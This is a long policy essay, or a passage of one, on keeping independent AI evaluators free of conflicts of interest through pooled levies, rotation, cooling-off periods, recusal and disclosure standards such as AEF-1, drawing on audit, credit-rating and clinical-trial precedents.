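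The current American government has shown little interest in creating such a right. Curi reports that the White House prefers that industry police itself under a voluntary framework. One official said that companies alarmed by the danger had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models." Some White House officials also consider the existing private evaluators too close to the leading labs. That would be a good argument for spending more on CAISI, but an administration can make this criticism without funding an alternative.

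### A voluntary pool

Labs can also pay into a common fund instead of paying evaluators directly. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the AI Safety Fund with just over $10 million. The money came from those four companies and from philanthropists, including Tallinn, Schmidt and the Packard Foundation, who are also linked to METR's income. The fund makes research grants, initially emphasizing new ways to test models, and was not designed to pay for regular audits of its contributors.

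The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund at first. After Meridian closed in 2025, the Forum took over, which brought the fund's management closer to the companies that had paid for it.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a much larger fund, to which each lab would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated in 2025 that this would come to 10 to 50 million dollars per company, in the same range as the audit fees of large American companies. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, and an independent nonprofit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. Evaluators could use a protected channel to report interference, and labs that retaliated would face sanctions.

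Pooling labs' contributions makes an evaluator less dependent on any one lab. Suppose five labs each contribute 20 million dollars a year to a fund, and an evaluator receives 5 million of it. If one lab leaves because it is angry about a report and the fund cuts every grant by a fifth, the evaluator loses 1 million dollars a year. A lab that had hired the evaluator directly could have taken away all 5 million.

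The fund's managers are more exposed to pressure from the lab. If the lab leaves, they lose 20 million dollars, four times what they pay the evaluator. The lab could hint that it will stay only if the fund stops using that evaluator, and the managers could protect the other evaluators' grants by giving in. The pressure then falls on the people who choose the evaluators instead of the evaluators themselves, and outsiders are less likely to notice it there.

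Sanctions can't keep a lab contributing to the fund, because it can escape them by resigning. A lab that resigns also saves 20 million dollars that its rivals are still paying, yet it may benefit just as much as they do from the public's trust in AI. A contract could make leaving less tempting by requiring each lab to pay several years' contributions in advance or give two years' notice. Without such terms, any member could withdraw its support at short notice. The contract would not bind a lab that never joins.

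### How the US audit regulator gets its money

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) doesn't depend on voluntary contributions. Congress created it in 2002, after Enron and WorldCom collapsed, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. It is a nonprofit corporation rather than a government agency, and the SEC oversees it.

Each year the board writes a budget and sends it to the SEC for approval. After subtracting income from other sources, the board charges the rest to public companies and securities dealers as an "accounting support fee". The budget for 2025 was about $400 million, and the fee provided about $375 million of it. Congress doesn't vote on this money each year.

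A public company pays according to its size:

company's fee = total charged to companies × company's market value ÷ combined market value of all paying companies

If companies owed $350 million in total, a company with 1% of their combined market value would pay $3.5 million. The calculation uses each company's average market value over the previous year, so a sudden fall in its share price doesn't change the bill much. Companies worth less than $75 million pay nothing, and investment funds have a higher threshold.

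Enforcement is simple because, with narrow exceptions, an auditor may not sign a clean opinion on the accounts of a company whose fee is overdue. Investors and stock exchanges expect audited accounts, so withholding the fee would hurt the company far more than paying it.

Setting the budget first and then dividing it among the labs gives the fund a steadier income than charging a fixed percentage of investment. Suppose five labs each spend $50 billion a year on AI. At Koivula and Tlaie's rate of 0.05%, each would pay $25 million and the fund would receive $125 million. If a financial crisis halved the labs' spending, the fund's income would fall to $62.5 million, perhaps just as the labs were cutting their own safety teams. Under the PCAOB's method, the budget would stay at $125 million until someone with authority over it changed it. If one lab shrank, the others would make up the difference.

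The PCAOB's fee pays for the regulator, not the audits. Each company still hires and pays its own auditor through a committee of its board. A levy that copied the PCAOB exactly would therefore fund inspectors to check AI evaluators' work, but the labs would still choose the evaluators. To remove that choice, the levy would also have to pay for the evaluations and be combined with a system like Gujarat's for assigning evaluators.

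### Attempts to abolish the board

No single company can punish the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) by refusing to pay the fee that funds it, but Congress can end the fee or abolish the board. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board within a year, moved its duties to the SEC and ended the fee. Supporters said this would remove duplication, while opponents feared the loss of experienced inspectors. In June the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not qualify for the procedure that let the bill pass with a simple majority, and senators dropped it.

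The board survived because of a rule about budget bills that wasn't designed to protect it. A separate bill could still abolish the board, though that would normally need 60 votes in the Senate.

The SEC can act much faster than Congress. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on the SEC's power to dismiss members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The SEC removed the board's chair, William Duhnke, in 2021. The next chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins. The SEC had leaders from different parties at the time of the two departures. It then approved a 2026 budget for the board that was about 9% smaller and cut board members' pay sharply.

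A 9% cut is survivable, and some of the savings may have been sensible. But a steady source of income doesn't protect a body whose leaders can lose their jobs whenever control of the commission that approves its budget changes. An AI levy would need rules on dismissing leaders as well as on money. The fund could also hold a year's spending in reserve, so that evaluators could finish and publish their current work if the legislature repealed the levy.

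### A levy on AI labs

Thousands of companies share the PCAOB's fee, and for most of them it is too small to be worth opposing. An AI levy would fall on a handful of labs. If five of them split a charge of 125 million dollars equally, each would pay 25 million dollars a year and have a strong incentive to lobby against it. Extending the charge to large companies that sell products built on frontier models would spread the cost, and some of the evaluators' funding would then come from companies that rely on their findings. It would also be harder to administer, because someone would have to decide which companies to include.

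Illinois has made evaluation compulsory without a levy. Its audit law, quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), requires large developers to "annually retain a third party", so each lab hires its own auditor. If the state instead collected the same fee and paid an assigned auditor, labs would not necessarily pay more.

In December 2026, Congress was considering three larger proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside labs. Even with a legal right to enter the labs, those evaluators would face the same yearly funding uncertainty as CAISI's staff if the department's ordinary budget paid their salaries.

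The MONITOR Act would require approval before a lab released an advanced model. This would make a levy easy to collect, because the regulator could refuse to consider an application until the lab had paid its share for the year. The charge should be due whether or not the lab applies, and the amount should not depend on how many models the regulator approves. Otherwise the regulator would earn more by approving more models, and would have the same reason to please the labs as an evaluator they had hired.

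## Rotation and limits on changing sides

A levy can secure an evaluator's income, but the same people may still assess the same lab for years, and some of them may hope to work there. Four tools can limit these pressures, but none removes them all. Rotation means replacing either the evaluating organisation or the person who leads its work.

| Tool | Influence it weakens | Influence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
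| Replacing the evaluating organisation after a set period | The hope of endless renewal, and familiarity with the lab | Staff members' hopes of a job at the lab |
| Replacing only the lead person | Personal ties and settled opinions | The organisation's wish to keep the lab's business or access |
| Fixing a term that the lab cannot cut short | Fear of dismissal after a frank report | The hope of a new contract when the term ends |
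| Requiring a cooling-off period before or after the work | Loyalty to a recent employer, and the prospect of a job or contract soon afterwards | Friendships, and jobs that start once the period is over |

### Europe's unused rule for rating agencies

In 2013 the European Union required rotation of the agencies that rate re-securitisations, which are securities built from slices of other securitised loans. Lawmakers believed an agency had an incentive to rate a long-standing client generously. They also thought clients avoided switching because investors might take a change of agency as a sign of trouble.

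ESMA's *Competition, choice and conflicts of interest in the credit rating industry* (2015), a review by the EU's markets supervisor, sets out the EU's rotation rule for credit rating agencies. An agency could rate new re-securitisations of assets from the same originator (the company, often a bank, whose loans are in the pool) for at most four years. It then could not rate new ones from that originator for as long as its contract had lasted, up to four years, but could keep updating the ratings it had already issued. Lawmakers started with re-securitisations because each one is typically unique, so a new agency would have less accumulated knowledge to replace.

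The rule exempted agencies with fewer than 50 people working on ratings or less than 10 million euros a year in income from ratings, because a newcomer that lost every client after four years would struggle to grow. The limit also stopped applying if at least four agencies each rated more than 10% of the outstanding re-securitisations of an originator's assets. A trade association doubted that anyone could collect the figures needed to claim this second exemption.

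By the time of the review, the market for re-securitisations had not recovered from the financial crisis, and no agency had rated a new one in the EU since the rule took effect on 20 June 2013. ESMA therefore had no rotated ratings to compare with unrotated ones. Even in a busy market, a contract signed on the first day would not have reached the four-year limit until June 2017, almost two years after the review. The rule is sometimes an awkward precedent for supporters of rotation, but it provides no evidence about whether rotation works. It is unlikely to provide any, because the EU's Securitisation Regulation has banned most re-securitisations since January 2019.

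Of the 62 responses ESMA collected, 30 opposed extending rotation to other kinds of rating and only three supported it. Issuers and agencies had existing relationships to protect, but six of the opponents were investors or investor associations, who stood to gain from less biased ratings. A common fear was that a rating would jump when a new agency applied a different method, even though nothing about the borrower had changed. The same could happen when a lab changes evaluators. If the outgoing and incoming evaluators both tested the same model in the year of the change, readers could see how much of any difference came from the methods.

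Most respondents also disliked the idea of a handover file. An incoming agency might find it hard to justify departing from its predecessor's rating, and an issuer could use the file to contest a lower rating from the new agency. An outgoing AI evaluator could avoid these problems by passing on its test code, records and a copy of the model, but holding back its conclusions until its successor had written down its own.

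The size of the pool is a harder problem. The EU's two-rating requirement also covers these securities, and only four agencies had ever rated re-securitisations there. An issuer that used two of them for four years would have had to hire the other two next. An issuer that used three would have had one left, too few to comply. More generally, if a lab needs k evaluators at a time, and each serves for T years and then stays away for C years, the pool must contain at least

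N = k × (T + C) / T

evaluators, rounded up to a whole number. Two evaluators at a time, with four years on and four years off, require a pool of four. With five years on and one year off, a pool of three is enough. Rotation is therefore possible in a small field if the terms are long and the breaks short. But an evaluator that expects to return after a year still has a reason to please whoever can invite it back, so the lab should not make that decision.

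### Changing the audit firm or only the partner

Company audits provide evidence on rotation that ratings do not. Since June 2016, listed companies, banks and insurers in the EU have had to change their audit firm after ten years. Member states can extend the limit to 20 years if the company holds a public tender, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. The old firm cannot return for four years. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the lead and reviewing partners to step aside after five years, but a company can keep the same firm indefinitely.

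Italy required listed companies to change audit firms long before the EU did, and for decades the limit was nine years. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that incoming firms worked about 17% more hours than normal in the first year while charging about 16% less, then more than recovered the discount through higher fees. The audited profit figures were of lower quality in a new firm's first three years than in later ones. The discount is a concern for independence as well as cost, because a firm that undercharges at first has to recover the money from the client later.

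Another Italian study, *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016), supports rotation more clearly. It found that auditors were most cautious about clients' profits in the last of their three-year terms, when they could not win another term and knew that a competitor would soon examine the same accounts. They also knew their clients better by then, so the approaching change may not explain all of their caution.

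From 2006, South Korea required listed companies to change audit firms after six years, but it abandoned the rule within about four years. Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014), in *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality and Audit Fees*, found that audits took more hours and cost more, without a clear gain in quality. Under a 2018 Korean law, a company that has chosen its own auditor for six years must accept one designated by the regulator for the next three. This addresses a weakness of ordinary rotation, which lets a company replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

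These studies mostly measure audit quality indirectly, from the part of a company's profit that rests on estimates rather than cash. Studies of voluntary changes are also harder to interpret because companies choose when to change auditors. Carcello and Nagy's *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2004) found more fraud in the first three years with a new auditor. This may be because unfamiliar auditors miss fraud, but companies planning fraud may also be keener to change auditors.

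The evidence for changing only the partner is more direct. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used Chinese records of the corrections auditors demanded before companies published their accounts. Auditors demanded corrections more often in the outgoing partner's last year and the incoming partner's first. The outgoing partner probably did not want a colleague to find mistakes, and the incoming partner brought a fresh view. The audit firm kept its records and most of its team throughout.

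In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US Congress ordered the GAO to study mandatory audit firm rotation. *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) reported that about 79% of the large audit firms and Fortune 1000 companies surveyed thought changing firms raised the risk of a failed audit in the early years. Most of the large audit firms expected first-year costs to rise by more than 20%. The GAO concluded that rotation might not be the most efficient way to strengthen independence, and recommended first seeing what the Act's other reforms achieved. The PCAOB reopened the question in 2011. In July 2013 the House voted 321 to 62 to forbid the board from requiring rotation, and the board dropped the project the following year.

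The audit firms and companies in the GAO's survey had an interest in keeping their relationships, but the Italian evidence supports their warning about a new auditor's early years. Large companies also have few audit firms to choose from, and some of those firms may be ineligible because they already sell the company consulting services. AI labs have even fewer evaluators to choose from.

Changing the lead person is therefore the better first step for AI evaluation. METR lists 25 technical staff on its website, and six METR people work inside Anthropic. If METR replaced two of the six each year, everyone would serve three years and four experienced people would always remain. Those who left could return to research before assessing another lab, since Anthropic already worries that METR might carry its secrets to competitors. Replacing METR itself would take much more work, because another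 organisation would have to learn the lab's systems and earn its trust while AI models changed every few months.

### Terms that cannot be cut short

In the first example of the cost of candour, a frank report cost the evaluator 2.4 million dollars in expected income by putting four more years of work at risk. If the lab had committed to those four years and could not withdraw, that cost would be zero.

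The pressure to please the lab can return near the end of an evaluator's term. If the lab may then offer a second contract worth 10 million dollars, a report that reduces the chance of that contract by 30 percentage points costs the evaluator 3 million dollars in expected revenue. Banning consecutive terms would remove this cost, but it would also remove a reason to do careful work, as happened in the last years of the 2003 settlement. A lottery weighted by the quality of past reports could restore that reason, because good work would bring assignments at other labs.

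A fixed-term contract has to guarantee access as well as payment. A lab could keep paying an evaluator while giving it nothing worth testing, and a contract that named particular models would soon be out of date. If the contract instead promised the same access as the lab's senior risk staff, as the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asks, the evaluator's access would expand as the lab's own tools did.

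The lab still needs a way to remove an evaluator that leaks secrets or does no work. The contract can list the grounds for removal and let an outsider decide whether one applies. It can also require a public notice if the engagement ends early, which the pilot behind METR's Frontier Risk Report did not. A poor choice of evaluator also does more harm when terms are long. A lab could reduce that risk by embedding two organisations with staggered terms, and each would know that the other could contradict it.

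### Analysts who joined the companies they rated

None of this protects an evaluation from an evaluator who hopes to work for the lab. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied this problem among credit analysts who left a rating agency to work for a company they had rated. They compared each analyst's ratings of the future employer with other agencies' ratings of that company at the same time.

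Cornaggia and colleagues found that analysts at rating agencies became more generous to their future employers in the months before they changed jobs. Their ratings of those companies became more favorable relative to a rival agency's. The companies' own finances are an unlikely explanation, because they should have affected both agencies' ratings. The study found no such inflation in the same analysts' ratings of other companies, so the analysts had not simply become more lenient.

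Favouritism, conscious or not, is the more likely explanation for the inflated ratings, because they also became less informative when compared with market measures of the companies' credit quality. The alternative is that analysts applied to companies they sincerely believed were doing well, and rated them generously for the same reason. The study covers only analysts who took the job, so it leaves out any who softened a rating and never received an offer.

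The hope of a better job can also improve an analyst's work. Kempf (2020), in *The Job Rating Game*, linked analysts' careers to the securities they rated and found that investment banks were more likely to hire accurate analysts. Analysts' ratings also tended to become more accurate when their chances of being hired by an investment bank improved. A total ban on moving to the industry could therefore make evaluators less careful, as well as harder to recruit.

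The two findings are compatible, because an ambitious analyst has reason both to do good work in general and to be lenient with the particular company they hope to join. A narrow rule that stops people from joining a company they have just assessed, but lets them join its competitors, would address the bias that Cornaggia and colleagues found while keeping most of the incentive that Kempf describes.

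In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act also requires a check when an analyst leaves for a company he or she helped rate. The rating agency must review the analyst's work on that company from the previous year and revise the rating if a conflict of interest influenced it. AI evaluators could adopt the same rule without waiting for a law. Staff would then know in advance that if they left for a lab they had assessed, someone would reread their most recent judgements of it.

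### Job talks during an assessment

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the clearest AI case. As Bak-Coleman notes, it disclosed that one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. Its answer to a standard question about simultaneous employment was still "No." That was correct, since the evaluator did not yet work for Anthropic, but the question was too narrow to catch the conflict.

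METR deserves credit for disclosing the talks, and its report was unflattering to Anthropic. One person's interest need not change a team's conclusions. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. An evaluator who wanted to please a future employer could favour a milder interpretation without writing anything false, and readers could not check that choice.

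Anthropic was preparing to go public, which may have added to the temptation. A job offer that included shares could have been worth far more than an evaluator's salary.

The published rules of evaluators and labs leave room for someone to evaluate a lab while discussing a job there. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Someone in job talks can meet both conditions. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it, but this would cover job talks only if Apollo counts a possible future salary as a financial interest. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose those that remain. Readers of such a disclosure would reasonably ask whether METR could have taken the evaluator off the work instead.

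### Recusal and hiring bans

Recusal means a person with a conflict of interest takes no part in the affected work. It should begin when either side first mentions a job, because the hope of an offer can influence an evaluator for months before the lab makes one. A colleague should then recheck any judgements the person has already made in the assessment.

When one member of a six-person embedded team is fully recused, the team loses a sixth of its capacity and perhaps the only person who understands a particular system. Bak-Coleman cites a compromise used by two American heart associations, whose policy lets an expert with a relevant company tie join a panel's discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Similarly, an evaluator discussing a possible job could explain to colleagues how a test works, but should not interpret its results, draft the conclusions or decide which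 redactions to challenge.

Social ties need similar rules. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and argues that under such rules METR might have to stop assessing Anthropic altogether. Withdrawing would be excessive if only some staff have close ties. METR could instead keep those people off the Anthropic team, provided enough qualified colleagues remained.

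Recusal does not address a job that an evaluator hopes for but has not yet discussed. A cooling-off period makes that job worth less to the evaluator. Consider a hypothetical evaluator who earns 250,000 dollars a year and could earn 1 million at the lab, a gain of 3 million over four years. If a frank report lowers the chance of getting the job from 50% to 30%, it costs the evaluator an expected 600,000 dollars, more than two years' salary. A one-year ban leaves only three of the four years at higher pay, which reduces the expected cost to 450,000 dollars. A two-year ban reduces it to 300,000. The reduction would be larger if the lab were unlikely to keep the job open.

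Banking offers a precedent for the length of a ban. Gyges quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, comparing embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. US federal law bars senior examiners from taking paid work at a bank for which they had continuing responsibility until a year after they leave the regulator. The 2003 settlement's bans lasted three years, but they applied to consultants and monitors who had many other possible clients. An AI specialist may have only a handful of potential employers, and three years is a long time in a field that changes this quickly.

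A private contract may not be enough to impose such a ban. California, where Anthropic, OpenAI and METR are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop people from taking a new job, and a lab's promise not to hire could face legal problems too. Legislators could write the ban into an AI audit law, as Congress did for bank examiners. Until they do, an evaluator could offer its departing lead staff a year's pay if they choose to wait before joining a lab they assessed. Two such departures a year would cost $500,000 at the salary in the example.

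People also move from labs to evaluators. Tom Cunningham had recently left OpenAI when METR credited him for work on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people and contributed to the GPT-4o system card, then co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model. The two projects concerned different risks, but he had an earlier connection to the product. Bak-Coleman objects that the evaluators' disclosure standard, AEF-1, covers current employment but neither of these cases. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

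A four-year ban on former lab staff would shut out too many people with useful knowledge. They know where a lab keeps its records and which of its tests are weak, and some left because they disagreed with how it was run. Brundage and colleagues proposed letting recent employees do narrow technical work but not lead assessments, which would keep most of that knowledge available. A year would be a sensible minimum before anyone leads an assessment of a former employer. Nobody should assess a system or safeguard that they helped to build, however long ago they left.

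## Disclosing conflicts of interest

Cooling-off periods and recusal remove some conflicts, but a field of a few hundred specialists can't exclude everyone with a tie to a lab. Evaluators usually disclose the remaining ties and let readers decide how far to trust the report. Disclosure helps only if it is detailed enough to act on and evaluators don't treat it as permission to be less careful.

### What readers need to know

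*Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* (Badoer, Demiroglu and James, 2019), a finance paper critical of S&P, contains a good short example of a disclosure. Its first page states that S&P had paid James as an expert in litigation over S&P's ratings of structured products. The note identifies the payer, the work and the subject, but omits the amount. It also states that the job had no effect on the conclusions, which readers cannot check. However, any bias would probably have favoured S&P, so the conflict gives readers little reason to doubt the criticism.

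An AI evaluator has more to disclose.

| Subject | Details a reader can use |
|---|---|
| Payments | Who paid, how much, when, and what share of the evaluator's income it was |
| In-kind support | Its market value, and whether the evaluator can use it for other work |
| Donors' stakes | Large donors' holdings in the lab and its competitors, at least in broad ranges |
| Equity | Lab shares held by the evaluator, its staff and their close relatives; shares in the evaluator held by any lab |
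| Past and prospective jobs | Work for the lab or a competitor in recent years, and any current job talks |
| The lab's edits | What the lab could remove or block, what it did remove, and whether this affected the conclusions |
| Unpublished evaluations | Every engagement the lab began with an outside evaluator, including those that ended without a report |

Transluce gives unusually exact figures for its income. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that gifts from OpenAI employees made up 6% of its revenue in 2025 and gifts from Anthropic employees 32%. Transluce took nothing from the labs themselves and, as of November 2026, had carried out no paid evaluations. The policy does not give the number of donors, so readers can't tell whether the 32% came from one person or many. It also counts only people who worked at a lab when they gave, so the figure would exclude a gift from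 someone who had left Anthropic a month earlier with millions of dollars in shares.

Readers need to know how a particular evaluation was funded, as well as the evaluator's general policy. Apollo Research generally asks for fair market pay and refuses other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. "Generally" allows for exceptions, so readers of Apollo's reports on OpenAI would still need to know what OpenAI paid for them.

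A disclosure that gives only the size of a grant can also leave out the most important fact about it. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, relies on a 36 million dollar grant from Coefficient Giving, and that a further 40 billion dollars a year in giving depended on two stock market listings. Readers who knew only about the grant would not know that future grants could depend on what investors will pay for AI companies.

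METR's Frontier Risk Report separated changes the companies could demand from those they could only suggest. The companies could remove private information about themselves. They also saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments but did not need their approval. The report opened by stating that, except where noted, METR knew of no redacted information that was important to its conclusions. But the companies had also removed supporting details that METR considered too minor to mention in that statement. A count of those removals would have let readers judge how much the word "important" excluded.

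Readers also need to be able to find a disclosure. *Audit Cards* (2025) draws on 28 earlier works to propose a template and checklist for reporting the context of an evaluation. Labs could add the completed template to the system cards they already publish, which would reach people who never visit the evaluator's website. The evaluator should write the disclosure, because a lab could shorten an awkward one and leave out the important details.

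### Evaluations that never appear

An evaluator can disclose everything about its own report and still leave readers misled, because the lab may have started other evaluations and abandoned them. Medicine has good evidence of how large this problem can become, because American drug regulators receive the results of trials that companies never publish. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used the regulator's files to trace 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The regulator judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made the result look positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the regulator had judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

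No single article could have revealed this. Turner and colleagues needed a list of the trials that existed, and a public register of engagements could provide the same kind of list for AI evaluations. The lab and the evaluator would each make an entry before work began. When the work ended, each would add a link to the report or its own reasons for not publishing one.

A reader could then correct for shopping. In the earlier example, each honest evaluator's estimate of how often an attack succeeds has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the lab publishes only the lowest estimate. The reader should add about 1.7 points to the published figure if the register shows two evaluations, 2.5 if it shows three, and 3.5 if it shows five. Without a register, the reader can't tell which correction to make, or whether any is needed. The parties' reasons for stopping an evaluation matter because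 one abandoned after a staff illness doesn't need the same correction as one abandoned after a bad early result.

Registration can also limit evaluators' choice of which results to report from an evaluation. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large US government-funded trials on heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit on their main measure. Afterwards, when researchers had to register trials and name that measure in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because better standard treatment may have made new benefits harder to find. Still, an AI register should include the main measure as well as the names and dates.

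Labs will object that an entry could reveal an unreleased model. An independent registrar could keep the entry sealed until the model's release or for six months, whichever came first. A sealed entry would also be compatible with METR's use of codenames.

A lab could still evade the register by informally asking several evaluators how strict they would be before signing with one, or by leaving an engagement out. To deter omissions, each system card should include a signed statement that the lab's entries are complete. A lab would then have to make a false statement to hide an evaluation, which is riskier than staying silent. Under such a rule, a company that withdrew from METR's pilot would have had to disclose that it took part, but not why it withdrew.

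### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum's disclosure standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), was first published in 2025 and applies to one evaluation at a time. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* summarises it as requiring that the evaluator have enough access, computing power and time, and control the scope, methods and presentation of results. At a minimum, the evaluator must be able to put open-ended queries to the model.

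The clauses on conflicts of interest differ in strength. Clause 2.2 requires that the system provider (the company whose system is being tested) "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." Clause 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Clause 2.4 requires it to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and is followed by specific items. Item 3 covers equity, including a competitor's stake in the evaluator, and item 5 covers staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors."

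Only clause 2.2 of AEF-1 rules out a relationship with a company. An evaluator with several serious conflicts could satisfy clause 2.4 by listing them all, so meeting AEF-1 does not prove that an evaluator is independent.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter cites early adoption of the AEF-1 standard by Transluce, METR and SecureBio. Transluce used it in a mental health evaluation and METR in its Frontier Risk Report. METR also answered AEF-1's questions in its November assessment of Anthropic. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that all three organisations were among the Forum's eight founding members and that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

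The first author of the AEF-1 standard, Conrad Stosz, is Transluce's head of governance, and the other authors include staff of METR and SecureBio. It is not improper for practitioners to write the first rules for their profession, but adoption by the organisations that wrote AEF-1 is weak evidence that a large commercial evaluator such as Accenture would accept it.

### METR's reasonable-person test

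The central test in METR's conflict policy is whether a reasonable, fully informed outsider would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman borrowed this test to judge METR's donors.

This test can catch conflicts that a checklist misses, such as the METR evaluator's job talks with Anthropic. It could also cover a marriage, a shared office or a donor's investments without anyone having to foresee each case.

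The test's weakness is that METR has to imagine the outsider's reaction, and people tend to judge their own conflicts leniently. METR has sometimes applied the test candidly, as when it disclosed its staff's social ties to lab employees in a passage that Gyges quotes. But readers cannot see the cases where METR decided no outsider would mind.

Real outsiders could make those decisions instead. METR could describe each doubtful case, without names, to five people who don't work in AI, such as an insurance underwriter and a retired judge. If two said the conflict would make them trust the assessment less, METR would disclose it. If four said so, METR would take the person off the work. The panel would cost little, and METR could publish how often it met and what it decided.

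### Five objections to AEF-1

Bak-Coleman published a critique of AEF-1 on 3 December 2026. The standard is about 19 pages long, while the medical journal editors' policy on conflicts of interest is about one. Nearly all of the standard's 39 references concern AI, and Bak-Coleman found that it does not engage with the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields. This omission matters more than the length, because other fields have already closed several of the same gaps.

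Recent employment is the clearest gap. Item 5 covers only current jobs, so METR's checklist for the Frontier Risk Report could omit Tom Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI. Clause 2.4's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts arguably covers this, but people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it. Item 5 needs a look-back period and a question about job negotiations.

Bak-Coleman is also right that clause 2.2 doesn't cover competitors. It forbids control only by the lab under test, so OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaking it. The omission is odd because items 3 and 5 both treat competitors as a possible source of bias. The open letter's condition is wider, covering ownership or governance by any frontier lab, and copying it into clause 2.2 would close most of the gap.

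AEF-1's terms cover direct equity held by an evaluator's spouse, spousal equivalent or dependant. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gave his shares in an AI company to his sister and whose father, an investor in the company, funds his evaluations through a charity. No specific question in the checklist would reveal either tie, though the general duty to disclose should if the evaluator is honest. AEF-1 could easily add parents, siblings and anyone who shares the evaluator's home. Listing every friend would be unworkable in such a small field, so METR's test is a better way to handle friendships.

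The objection about future access is correct, because an evaluator can meet every condition for the current evaluation and still worry about whether the lab will invite it back. Better wording can't fully solve this problem. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* includes continuity in its definition of independence, and treats computing credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. AEF-1 could at least require disclosure of whether the next engagement was already settled when the evaluator wrote its report, and who could cancel it.

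Bak-Coleman's last complaint is that AEF-1 doesn't require donors' stakes in AI companies to be disclosed. Transluce goes further than AEF-1 by reporting gifts from lab employees, but its rule doesn't cover former employees or outside investors. An evaluator may not know what its donors own, but it could require them to declare their stakes in broad ranges before it accepts any gift above, say, 5% of its yearly income.

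The specific questions therefore have all five gaps. The general duty in clause 2.4 means the standard lets fewer conflicts go undisclosed than Bak-Coleman suggests. However, that duty relies on evaluators to recognise their own conflicts, and a disclosure standard should be designed for evaluators who can't.

### Goodfire as a test case

Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an assessor of OpenAI, in 2025. This is a real conflict of interest, yet several sets of rules can allow it. Clause 2.2 does not prohibit the investment, because Anthropic is not the lab being assessed. If Anthropic still holds its stake, item 3 would require Goodfire to disclose it in an evaluation that followed AEF-1.

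Other rules would not forbid the arrangement either. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but here a lab holds equity in the evaluator. Apollo's ban on investments from labs it evaluates would stop a company in Goodfire's position from assessing Anthropic but not OpenAI. The Forum's letter forbids ownership or governance by a lab, but a small stake probably counts as neither.

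The importance of Anthropic's stake in Goodfire depends on its size and the rights attached to it. OpenAI reportedly offered 5 billion dollars for Goodfire, and at that price each 1% would be worth 50 million dollars. A shareholder with 1% could not normally dismiss the managers, but one with a board seat might influence them or learn something about OpenAI's models. OpenAI could have read about the investment before it chose Goodfire, and may have decided that it was harmless. Members of the public need a sentence in each Goodfire report that gives the percentage, any board or information rights, and the barriers that keep OpenAI's secrets from Anthropic. The report should also mention the rejected takeover offer, because hope of a better one could make Goodfire lenient toward OpenAI. Readers shouldn't assume that this cancels out the pressure from Anthropic's stake.

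### Can disclosure make advice worse?

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested the effects of disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance and earned more if they guessed its value accurately. Advisers who had examined the jar closely suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the participant's guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Only some participants learned that their adviser wanted a high guess.

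| What the adviser earned more for | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

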